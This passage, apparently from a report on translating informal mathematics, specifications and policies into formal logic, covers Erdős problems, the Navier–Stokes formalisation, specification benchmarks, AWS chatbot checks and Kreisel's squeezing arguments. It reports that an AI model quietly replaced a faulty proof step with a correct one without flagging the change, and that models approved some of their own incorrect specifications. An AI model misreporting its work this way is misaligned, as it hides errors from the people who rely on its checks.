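Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding context from 146 of the pairs. In 85 of these, the English then had two possible readings, and the translation was faithful under only one of them. The correct answer was that the available text did not settle the matter, but Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. When it saw the context for each reading, it judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases. It can apply an interpretation it is given, but it usually fails to notice that it needs one. This weakness is worrying for anyone who wants AI to write specifications, because a system that picks one reading without flagging the ambiguity gives the user no reason to check it.

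An obvious response is to use several imperfect judges, but each added judge can either reduce or increase the share of wrong translations. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyze systems that keep revising a translation until it passes every check. Suppose the existing checks lead to a correct translation for 70% of problems and a wrong one for 10%, and a new check rejects 5% of those correct translations and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. By their theorem, if the sequence of candidate translations stays the same, the share of problems with a wrong result will then be between 4% and 13.5%. It can rise above 10% because the system revises any correct translation that the new check rejects, and the next version to pass may be wrong.

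The theorem can be used only if the judges' error rates are known, and measuring those rates requires translations that people have already judged faithful or unfaithful. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used the same language model to write the translations and to assess the final results.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a large translation project that relied on AI judges. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it had checked faithfulness mostly with other AI systems. Members of the Lean community then read some of the results. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another reported that the algebraic geometry the system had proved was exactly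 what Mathlib already contained. These forum comments cover only parts of the project and are not a systematic audit, but they suggest that the AI judges missed errors that experts could see quickly.

### Proofs of the wrong problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Volunteers and Google DeepMind have translated several hundred of the problems into Lean, in a library called Formal Conjectures. Since 2025, AI systems have proved some of these formal statements, and mathematicians have had to decide whether the proofs solve Erdős's problems.

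In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 without human help. Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. He suspected the statement had an issue.

Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's site. The mathematician Terence Tao found that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the conjecture, which made it a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. Bloom pointed out that an earlier paper had asked a harder version, and that Erdős posed the easier one in later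 papers.

The proof was therefore valid, and the translation may well have been faithful to the written problem. But the written problem was itself incomplete, which Krentsel and colleagues would call a requirement gap. Comparing the English with the Lean could not have revealed the gap, because finding it required knowing what Erdős had been interested in.

Problem 728 had a more satisfying outcome. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI acting autonomously. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics. Because the Lean proof came first, a mistake in the translation would not have cast doubt on the formal theorem.

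Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give a first-hand account of how often the exact statement matters. Another team had run a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures. It resolved nine, which came from seven problems:

| Problems | What the agent settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | The problem, without ambiguity |
| 741 | Two of three readings of the word "density" in one part |
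| 12 | Two of the three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

Problem 741 is the clearest case of an English statement that allows several formal translations. The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the fraction of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this fraction never approaches a single value as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. Someone who asked only whether Erdős's conjecture is true could have received either answer, with a valid proof, depending on which definition the translator chose.

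Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, he and Bloom needed statements that AI systems could not solve by exploiting a bad translation. Bloom chose 68 conjectures. Formal Conjectures already had Lean statements for 50 of them, and where it had several for one problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Epoch autoformalised the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each statement against the original problem. Where Erdős had left the question vague, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit.

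A program called Comparator then checks each submission against the chosen statements. It accepts a submission only if the proof is of exactly the same statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms, so an AI can't change the translation to make the proof easier. People have to judge faithfulness only once, for 68 short statements, instead of for every long proof. This is a sensible use of an expert's time, but it depends heavily on one reader, and experts sometimes approve an unfaithful statement, as the ProofNet example shows. Nobody has published an error rate for such reviews.

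In the official test, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

For one of Astra's successes, the written account also goes beyond the Lean proof. Problem 74 concerns graphs in which every part with *n* vertices can be made easy to colour by deleting at most *f(n)* edges. Astra proved in Lean that, for some function *f* that grows without limit, three colours are enough for any such graph. Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's argument also works for a specific function, roughly log *n* divided by log log *n*. They may well be right, but Lean has checked only that some suitable function exists.

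### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. OpenAI published a paper with a proof that this can happen, and a Lean repository that it described as formalising the paper's results.

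Bastounis and colleagues found places where the paper and the Lean code differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a zero-average function *F* of two periodic variables and the function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is *F*. The lemma bounds the derivatives of φ in terms of those of *F*. In the paper, bounding the first *m* derivatives of φ requires *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5.

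The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. One can write *F* as a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as |*k*| to the power −(*m* + 4). Solving for φ can make each wave larger by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can add a factor of |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>. The resulting exponents are:

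- in the paper: −(*m* + 4) + *m* + 1 = −3
- in Lean: −(*m* + 5) + *m* + 1 = −4

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so both arguments work. This short calculation suggests that the paper's lemma is true. But Lean has not checked the lemma, which is stronger than the Lean theorem because it assumes less about *F*.

The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues examined in detail affects both a result and its proof. The paper bounds a quantity related to pressure, and cites a published theorem at one step. The Lean code proves a different bound, which involves an additional quantity, without using the cited theorem. The Lean proof would therefore still have compiled if the paper had applied that theorem incorrectly.

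Bastounis and colleagues argue that such mismatches are a natural result of how AI systems formalise proofs, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Given a formal theorem and a written proof, the system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process does not reward it for following the written argument, and if that argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

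They tested this with the true claim that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same proof in Lean. The factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

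It helps to separate the questions that a reader of OpenAI's announcement might have:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal theorem true? | Lean, if the trusted base is sound |
| Does the formal theorem mean that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up? | People who read the theorem and the definitions it uses |
| Is the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 true? | A reader of the paper, or a Lean proof of that exact lemma |
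| Is the written argument valid? | Referees, who have to read it as they would any other proof |

Neither mismatch concerns the final theorem. If its Lean statement is faithful, the famous problem is settled even if the paper is full of mistakes. The written argument still matters because mathematicians will want to understand why the flow breaks down, and some will reuse the lemmas in their own work. Anyone who cites Lemma 8.6 as "verified in Lean" would be relying on a claim that Lean did not verify.

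AI can help find such mismatches as well as create them. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about each of these two passages, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes, and they confirmed it by hand. But they had told it where to look, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss many defects in an open-ended search. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a later section examines.

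*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a written proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and uses Lean's result for a step only if a model judges the translation faithful. On 350 olympiad-style problems, it correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of the proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. The improvement shows that formal evidence can help check informal arguments, but the system still gets almost one proof in five wrong and relies on a model's judgement to decide which Lean results to use.

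Users of a verified toolkit can mostly avoid this last problem. A water company that installs a verified control plane has no written proof for the Lean version to match, and it doesn't need to know why the theorem is true. But it does need to know what the theorem means. Bloom faced the same difficulty with the Erdős problems, but the company faces it in a field where nobody has spent decades agreeing on the definitions.

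## Can rules and requirements in ordinary language be turned into checkable ones?

Unlike mathematicians, people who ask for a program or draft a refund policy often haven't decided what their words should mean in every case. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings fit the English, so the translator has to find out which one the user wants.

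### From tests to full specifications

Intent formalisation is Lahiri's name for translating what a user wants from a program into statements that a computer can check. These statements can cover as much or as little as the user needs:

- A test gives the correct output for one input, such as [1, 3, 4] for the list above.
- A code contract is a condition that the program checks whenever it runs, such as "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input".
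- A logical contract is a condition that a verifier proves for all inputs, in a language such as Dafny.
- A domain-specific language is a notation for one type of task, and a description in it is complete enough for software to generate the program.

A few tests take little work and may rule out the most likely misunderstandings. In a much larger effort, researchers used AI agents to translate the written standards for 20 network formats into a domain-specific language. Software then used the translations to generate verified programs for reading messages in those formats.

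Full specifications are easy to get wrong, and even the faulty sorting specification from the first section can take several attempts to repair. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3], so the output should be [1, 3, 3]. The first row below is the original:

| Specification | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | [ ] |
| The output is in ascending order, and every number in it is in the input | [ ] |
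| As above, and every number in the input is in the output | [1, 3] |
| The output is in ascending order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None |

The empty list satisfies the first two specifications because it has no numbers that could be out of order or missing from the input. The fourth specification allows only the correct output for numbers, but it can allow more than one output for records. For example, if an emergency department sorts patients by urgency and two are equally urgent, the specification allows either order. The department probably wants whoever arrived first to stay first, but nobody has written that requirement down.

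Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. Automated testing found the gap. The basic method is to take a case with a known correct output, change the output and check that the specification rejects the changed version. For example, if [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], the specification ought to reject [ ].

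Somebody still has to supply the correct outputs, and Lahiri argues that only the user can do so with authority. To make this easier, a system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs from the user's request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those. If the request is for the common elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that the result should not contain repeats, perhaps without having thought about it before. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

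The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also depends on the candidate programs disagreeing. If they are all based on the same misreading of the request, TiCoder has no disagreement to ask about.

### Scoring the specifications themselves

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which ARIA cites on progress in verified programming, gave AI models formal specifications and scored the programs and proofs they wrote. Newer benchmarks score specifications that the models write themselves. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, using Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. A specification passed only if it correctly accepted or rejected every test case, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many cases came from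 contestants' attempts to break one another's programs, so they reflect mistakes that people make.

One of their illustrations is a program that has to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that only requires the position to contain 20 would also accept the second or third 20. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) has an example of the opposite mistake, where the English allowed any position and the generated specification insisted on the first. If a specification is too weak, a verifier can approve wrong programs, and if it is too strong, the verifier will reject correct ones. (Researchers call these failures "unsound" and "incomplete" but disagree about which is which.)

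The best model in Agarwal and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Programming results were available for 187 of these problems, and it had written a correct Python program for 153 of them. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 incorrect ones.

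These models are no longer current, and specialised training helps a lot. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model by rewarding specifications that agreed with test cases. At least one of the model's four attempts succeeded on 84.3% of the 300 problems in their benchmark, which was better than any frontier model they tested. The programs in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* were easier, and the generated conditions for 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent to those experts had written.

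Some low scores reflect difficulty with proving more than with writing specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, counted a specification as good only if an AI system could prove that it accepted every correct test case and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The best model scored 28%. But on specifications written by experts, the best AI prover completed the first half of this check for only 30%.

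A bigger difficulty is that the answer keys contain mistakes. In the AuXSpec benchmark, every problem has two versions of its specification, one for proofs and one that a computer can run, with a Lean proof that they agree. Experts who compared these with the original problems found nine cases in which the proof was valid but both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 61 suspicious reference specifications from a set of 762 and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version. They also checked 7,081 cases in which Verus had accepted an AI-written specification and its proof. Only 42.3% passed three further checks on the specification. Not all the others were wrong, since a failed check can mean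 only that Verus did not find a proof, but some were clearly too weak. For a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, one specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9].

### A chatbot and a price list

Companies already use similar methods to check what chatbots tell customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered a service called Automated Reasoning checks since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

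1. A language model reads a policy document passage by passage and writes variables and rules in a logical language.
2. People who know the policy can review the rules, which the software displays in structured English, and try them on example questions.
3. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, such as the customer's age, and a conclusion.
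4. If the three translations don't agree, the checker reports that the meaning is ambiguous.
5. If they agree, a solver (a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true together) tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises.

The checker labels an answer "valid" if it follows from the rules and premises, "invalid" if the rules contradict it, and "satisfiable" if the rules and premises leave it open. It returns "impossible" if the premises contradict the rules, because any answer would follow from a contradiction.

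An and colleagues use the price list of a park as an example. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount comes with a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A tax of 10% applies to the "final expense". A senior asks a chatbot whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and it answers no.

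Without credits, the price is 0.6 × 37.50 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much. With credits, the price before tax rises to 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125. But 15 credits cover $15 of this and cost only $9, so the visitor spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. The checker therefore returned "satisfiable" and showed one case where the senior gets in and one where they don't. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

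This is a good demonstration of what a solver adds. But the calculation depends on two choices that the price list leaves open. The tax might apply to what the visitor spends or to the full price including the part paid in credits. The senior discount might be automatic, or a visitor might be able to decline it and avoid the $10 fee:

| Tax applies to | Senior discount | Cheapest entry | Is $35.40 enough? |
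|---|---|---|---|
| What the visitor spends | Automatic | $35.34 | Yes |
| The full price | Automatic | $35.75 | No |
| What the visitor spends | Optional | $34.65 | Yes |
| The full price | Optional | $35.25 | Yes |

An and colleagues' calculation matches the first row. If the park taxes the full price and applies the discount automatically, the chatbot was right. In all four cases the solver would correctly derive what follows from the rules it is given, so somebody has to ask the park which row describes its rules.

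### What the 99% measures

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" but did not explain what AWS had measured. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs".

The closest published measurement is in An and colleagues' paper, and they made it themselves on a test set that is not public. They started from ConditionalQA, an existing collection of questions about policy documents with answers by human annotators. They then produced wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or negating a claim. The checker judged each of the 563 examples three times, using rules that no person had reviewed:

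| | Checker approved | Checker did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 99.4% of all 1,689 decisions were not wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. Their checker's accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. The 99.4% is a frequency on one test set, not a proved bound for future conversations, which a later section discusses.

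The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and argue that an airline is worse off if its chatbot wrongly promises refunds to thousands of customers than if it often passes questions to staff. The chatbot can also use the checker's explanation to revise its answer. On real policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, though the approvals came from the checker itself.

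The logic's contribution is less clear. An and colleagues had three language models vote on each answer and approved only unanimous choices. This method wrongly approved 30 answers, three times as many as the checker, but it also approved 366 correct answers, more than twice as many. Of the approved answers, 7.6% were wrong with voting and 5.6% with the checker, so most of the checker's reduction in wrong approvals came from approving fewer answers.

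Human review of the rules seems to help more. In one case study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy into checkable rules. The checker then approved 20 of 44 correct answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. There were only 62 test questions, and the reviewers had already used some of them while making corrections.

One error involved passengers the airline had denied boarding. The policy begins with a general rule that people who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later. The translation made both the rule and the exceptions unconditional, so it treated a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible. A careful reader could fix that from the document alone. Another passage offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether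 a passenger who waited and then took the flight can claim it, and only the airline can settle that.

Even with a perfect translation, a valid answer can be wrong. The premises come from the conversation, and the customer may have misremembered the length of the delay. The policy may be out of date, or the law may entitle passengers to more than the policy offers.

### Other ways to divide the work

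Developers have less to translate if they check actions instead of sentences. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a system that translates an AI agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. Software outside the agent then enforces the rules on what the agent tries to do. An action such as a payment already has an exact form, with an amount and a recipient, so no language model has to interpret it when the software checks it. The instructions still have to be translated faithfully into rules. A parser detects contradictions and rules that have no effect, but a language model judges whether the rules match the original instructions.

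*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) keeps more of the interpretation informal. It describes a system that checks confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. The system represents the policy as logical rules and uses language models to answer narrow questions about what each agreement contains. A lawyer can check those answers one at a time, which is easier than checking a single overall verdict.

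People also need help understanding what formal rules allow. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a cloud access policy permits. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. Such descriptions may matter as much as better translation, because the person with the authority to approve a rule often can't read it in code.

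### Statutes as programs

Governments have long had to turn statutes into software, for example to calculate taxes. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for this purpose, describes the usual process. Lawyers write their interpretation of the statute as a detailed specification in ordinary language. Programmers often find this specification ambiguous or incomplete, and spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

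With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work together on one document, in which each piece of the statute appears next to the code that implements it. The programmer writes the code, and the lawyer checks it against the text and answers the programmer's questions when the text doesn't settle them. Catala also has a built-in way to express a general rule with exceptions, the structure that AWS's translation got wrong in the refund policy.

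The Catala team asked 18 law students to read its program for Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The seller must have owned the home and used it as a "principal residence" for at least two of the five years before the sale. A programmer has to decide how long two years is, because two years can contain 730 or 731 days. A US Treasury regulation accepts either 24 full months or 730 days.

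"Principal residence" is harder to replace with a number. For someone who divides the year between two homes, the answer depends on circumstances such as where they work and where their family lives. The program can leave the term undefined and take a person's decision as an input. Similarly, if a rule excuses a "reasonable" delay, an official decides whether the delay was reasonable, and the program works out what follows. One could then prove that the program calculates the correct tax given the official's decision, but the proof would not show that the decision was right.

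Replacing "reasonable" with "at most 30 days" would make the whole rule checkable, but it would also change the rule. Someone with a good excuse for a 31-day delay would lose a protection the statute gave them. A legislature may decide that the added certainty justifies this loss, but a programmer has no authority to make that choice.

In all these cases, translating the text into a formal language requires choosing between readings that the original left open, and someone with the authority to choose must do so. The user can make that choice for a list of duplicates, and the park's managers can make it for their price list. For a statute, the choice belongs to legislators, regulators and courts, and a court may later reject the reading that the programmers used.

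But they learn of the choice only if someone notices it. TiCoder and AWS's checker both detect ambiguity by looking for disagreement between AI outputs, so they miss it when all the outputs reflect the same reading. Feng and colleagues found that even GPT-6 Astra usually failed to detect when a mathematical statement could have two meanings. Developers should therefore make translation tools search explicitly for alternative readings and show the person responsible a case in which the readings give different results.

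## Can a translation from informal to formal be proved correct?

Someone with authority can choose between two readings of a rule, but the choice doesn't prove that a formula expresses the chosen reading. Trying to prove it seems to lead to a regress. To prove that a formal definition captures an informal concept, such as harm, a developer would need a formal version of the concept, and would then have to prove that this version captures the concept too.

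Mathematicians can prove things about a concept without first formalising it, which the regress assumes is impossible. *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) gives the example of a standard theorem that some functions are computable by an algorithm but are not "primitive recursive". The theorem relies on an exact definition of primitive recursive functions but only an informal concept of an algorithm, and nobody doubts the proof. If proofs can use informal concepts, it may be possible to prove that an informal concept matches a formal definition.

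### Kreisel's squeezing argument

The logician Georg Kreisel gave the best-known proof of this kind in a paper he presented in London in 1965 and published in 1967. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) describes the background. Kreisel wrote that formal rigour consists in checking that a derivation follows given rules, so it can't help anyone choose the rules or the concepts. To choose them, he proposed "informal rigour", which means analysing an intuitive notion precisely enough to prove things about it.

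His argument has three premises, where *S* and *N* are formal conditions:

- Whatever meets *S* falls under *C*, so *S* is sufficient.
- Whatever falls under *C* meets *N*, so *N* is necessary.
- Whatever meets *N* meets *S*, which is a mathematical theorem.

It follows that *C*, *S* and *N* cover exactly the same cases. The theorem makes this unusual. By contrast, a man over seven feet is certainly tall and a man under five feet is not, but many men are in between, so these two conditions don't determine who is tall.

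Kreisel applied the argument to logical validity. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Consider this one:

- Some doctors are tired.
- Some tired people make mistakes.
- Therefore, some doctors make mistakes.

We can replace "doctors" with "even numbers", "tired people" with "numbers above 3", and "make mistakes" with "are odd". The premises are still true, but the conclusion is now that some even numbers are odd. The argument is therefore invalid, even if its conclusion about doctors is true.

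The definition is informal because nobody has specified how far the reinterpretations may range. They might involve infinite collections of any size, or collections too large to count as sets. An argument could conceivably fail only in one of these. Kreisel showed that this can't happen in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" applied to objects:

- *S* is that the argument has a proof in a standard system of rules. Each rule leads only from truths to truths, whatever the non-logical words mean, so any argument with a proof is valid.
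- *N* is that no reinterpretation in terms of natural numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Whatever else counts as a reinterpretation, these do, so any valid argument meets *N*.
- The theorem is that every argument that meets *N* has a proof. It follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem for first-order logic.

An invalid argument therefore always has a counterexample among the natural numbers, and people can agree on which arguments are valid even if they disagree about how large a collection can be.

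### What people still have to accept

The general argument is easy to write in Lean:

```
theorem squeeze {α : Type} (S C N : α → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ a, S a → C a) (h2 : ∀ a, C a → N a)
    (h3 : ∀ a, N a → S a) : ∀ a, C a ↔ S a :=
  fun a => ⟨fun h => h3 a (h2 a h), h1 a⟩
```

Here `C` is any property that satisfies `h1` and `h2`. Lean can check a proof of `h3` for Kreisel's two conditions, but it can't check that the ordinary concept of validity satisfies `h1` and `h2`. *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post, quotes a 2016 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics in which Timothy Chow made essentially this objection. He wrote that only the part of the argument about a precise stand-in for the concept is mathematical, and that people have to affirm separately that the stand-in and the concept are related.

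Chow is right, but the argument is still useful because it lets people judge two one-way claims, each close to obvious, instead of judging directly whether "valid" and "has a proof in this system" always coincide. An informal premise remains, so this is not a proof in the sense of a formal guarantee, but the premise is much easier to accept than the conclusion.

Philosophers also dispute which concept Kreisel captured. Hartry Field wrote in 2008 that Kreisel's argument shows that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. Peter Smith replies that there is no single intuitive notion. Logicians disagree, for example, about whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether premises must be relevant to the conclusion. It is also unclear whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, because water can't fail to be H₂O, but the form of the argument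 doesn't guarantee that.

He distinguishes three levels. People start with a jumble of ideas about validity. They then settle on a more precise but still informal idea, such as "valid in virtue of form". Finally, they reach the formal definitions. Kreisel's argument connects the last two levels. The step from the first level to the second is a choice between readings, like deciding what "remove duplicates" means, and no theorem shows that it was the only reasonable choice.

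### Computability, a contested case

According to the Church–Turing thesis, an algorithm can compute a function on the natural numbers exactly when a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised device that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on a tape. Most people accept the thesis because very different definitions of computability turned out to cover the same functions and nobody has found a counterexample. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Peter Smith argues that a squeezing argument could prove the thesis, and acknowledges that this is a minority view.

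The sufficient condition is easy to find, because a Turing machine's table is an algorithm. The necessary condition is much harder. Alan Turing argued in 1936 that a person who calculates by fixed rules can use only finitely many different symbols, since an infinite supply would include some too similar to tell apart. The person can also see only a limited part of the page at once, and can't jump arbitrarily far to another part. But Turing's machines have a workspace with a fixed shape, while people insert extra sheets and throw old ones away. The necessary condition must allow everything that counts as an algorithm, but still be strict enough for someone to prove that a Turing machine can do the same work.

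Here too, people have to make the concept precise first. "Can be computed" might mean by people or by machines, actual or ideal. The thesis concerns an agent with fixed abilities and unlimited time and paper. After 90 years of work on a concept far simpler than harm, experts still disagree about whether such a proof is possible.

### Replacing a concept instead of capturing it

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a less demanding aim in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it "explication", which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, but also precise, simple and useful for stating general laws. For example, zoologists replaced an everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one. Carnap thought that whether the new concept is correct has no exact answer, but that people can still ask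 whether it is a good replacement.

Kreisel debated the two methods with the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dean and Kurokawa write that Kreisel saw himself as defending something like old-fashioned conceptual analysis against a prevailing relativism. Explication has an advantage for formal guarantees because it doesn't require anyone to find a hidden exact meaning. But people may read the result in the old sense, so a developer who proves that a system never causes "harm" under a new definition has to tell users which ordinary harms that definition omits.

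Many concepts may have no exact meaning to find. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts we apply to the physical world have "open texture", meaning that no definition covers every situation that might arise. One of his examples is a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by setting a numerical cutoff, because even a rule that seems precise may not settle an unexpected case. For most of history, for example, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing. Mechanical ventilators could keep such a person breathing, so doctors and legislators had to decide whether that person was dead.

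Even one contested case is enough to defeat a squeezing argument. Suppose doctors disagree about whether some outcome is harmful. If the outcome met the sufficient condition for harm, *S*, the doctors who consider it harmless would reject *S*. If it failed the necessary condition, *N*, the doctors who consider it harmful would reject *N*. So if everyone accepts both conditions, the outcome meets *N* but not *S*, and the theorem that Kreisel's argument needs is false.

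### A formal definition of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that a good definition is possible. Theirs uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. One variable is the outcome, and each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also contains a default utility, roughly what the person could normally expect. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

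- **H1:** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2:** The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For "strict harm" they add a condition:

- **H3:** The actual outcome is no better than what would have happened under that alternative.

To test for causation, one changes the action in the model and checks whether the outcome changes, optionally holding some other variables at their actual values. Holding variables fixed matters when there is a second threat. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where rebels were about to attack and would have killed everyone. Under a simpler definition, by which an action harms people only if they would have been better off without it, the drone didn't harm the refugees. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed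 nobody. The refugees then survive in the model without the bomb, so the bombing caused their deaths, and it harmed them if the default is being alive.

The default utility separates harm from a failure to help. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but does no harm where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be identical in both places, and only the default differs.

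Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. A collision is eight seconds away, but the car's designers assume that its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. No injury has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5, and hitting the other car 0. The verdict depends on the model:

| Options in the model | Default utility | Harm? | Strict harm? |
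|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the fence or do nothing | 1 | Yes | No |
| Hit the fence, do nothing, or alert Bob, who then avoids both | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Either set of options | 0.5 | No | No |

The first row counts as harm because, if we hold fixed that Bob didn't hit the other car, he would have been unhurt without the turn into the fence. It isn't strict harm because doing nothing would actually have been worse. Beckers and colleagues discuss the first two rows, and the third follows from H1. They say reasonable people can disagree about the options and the default, and they see this flexibility as an advantage.

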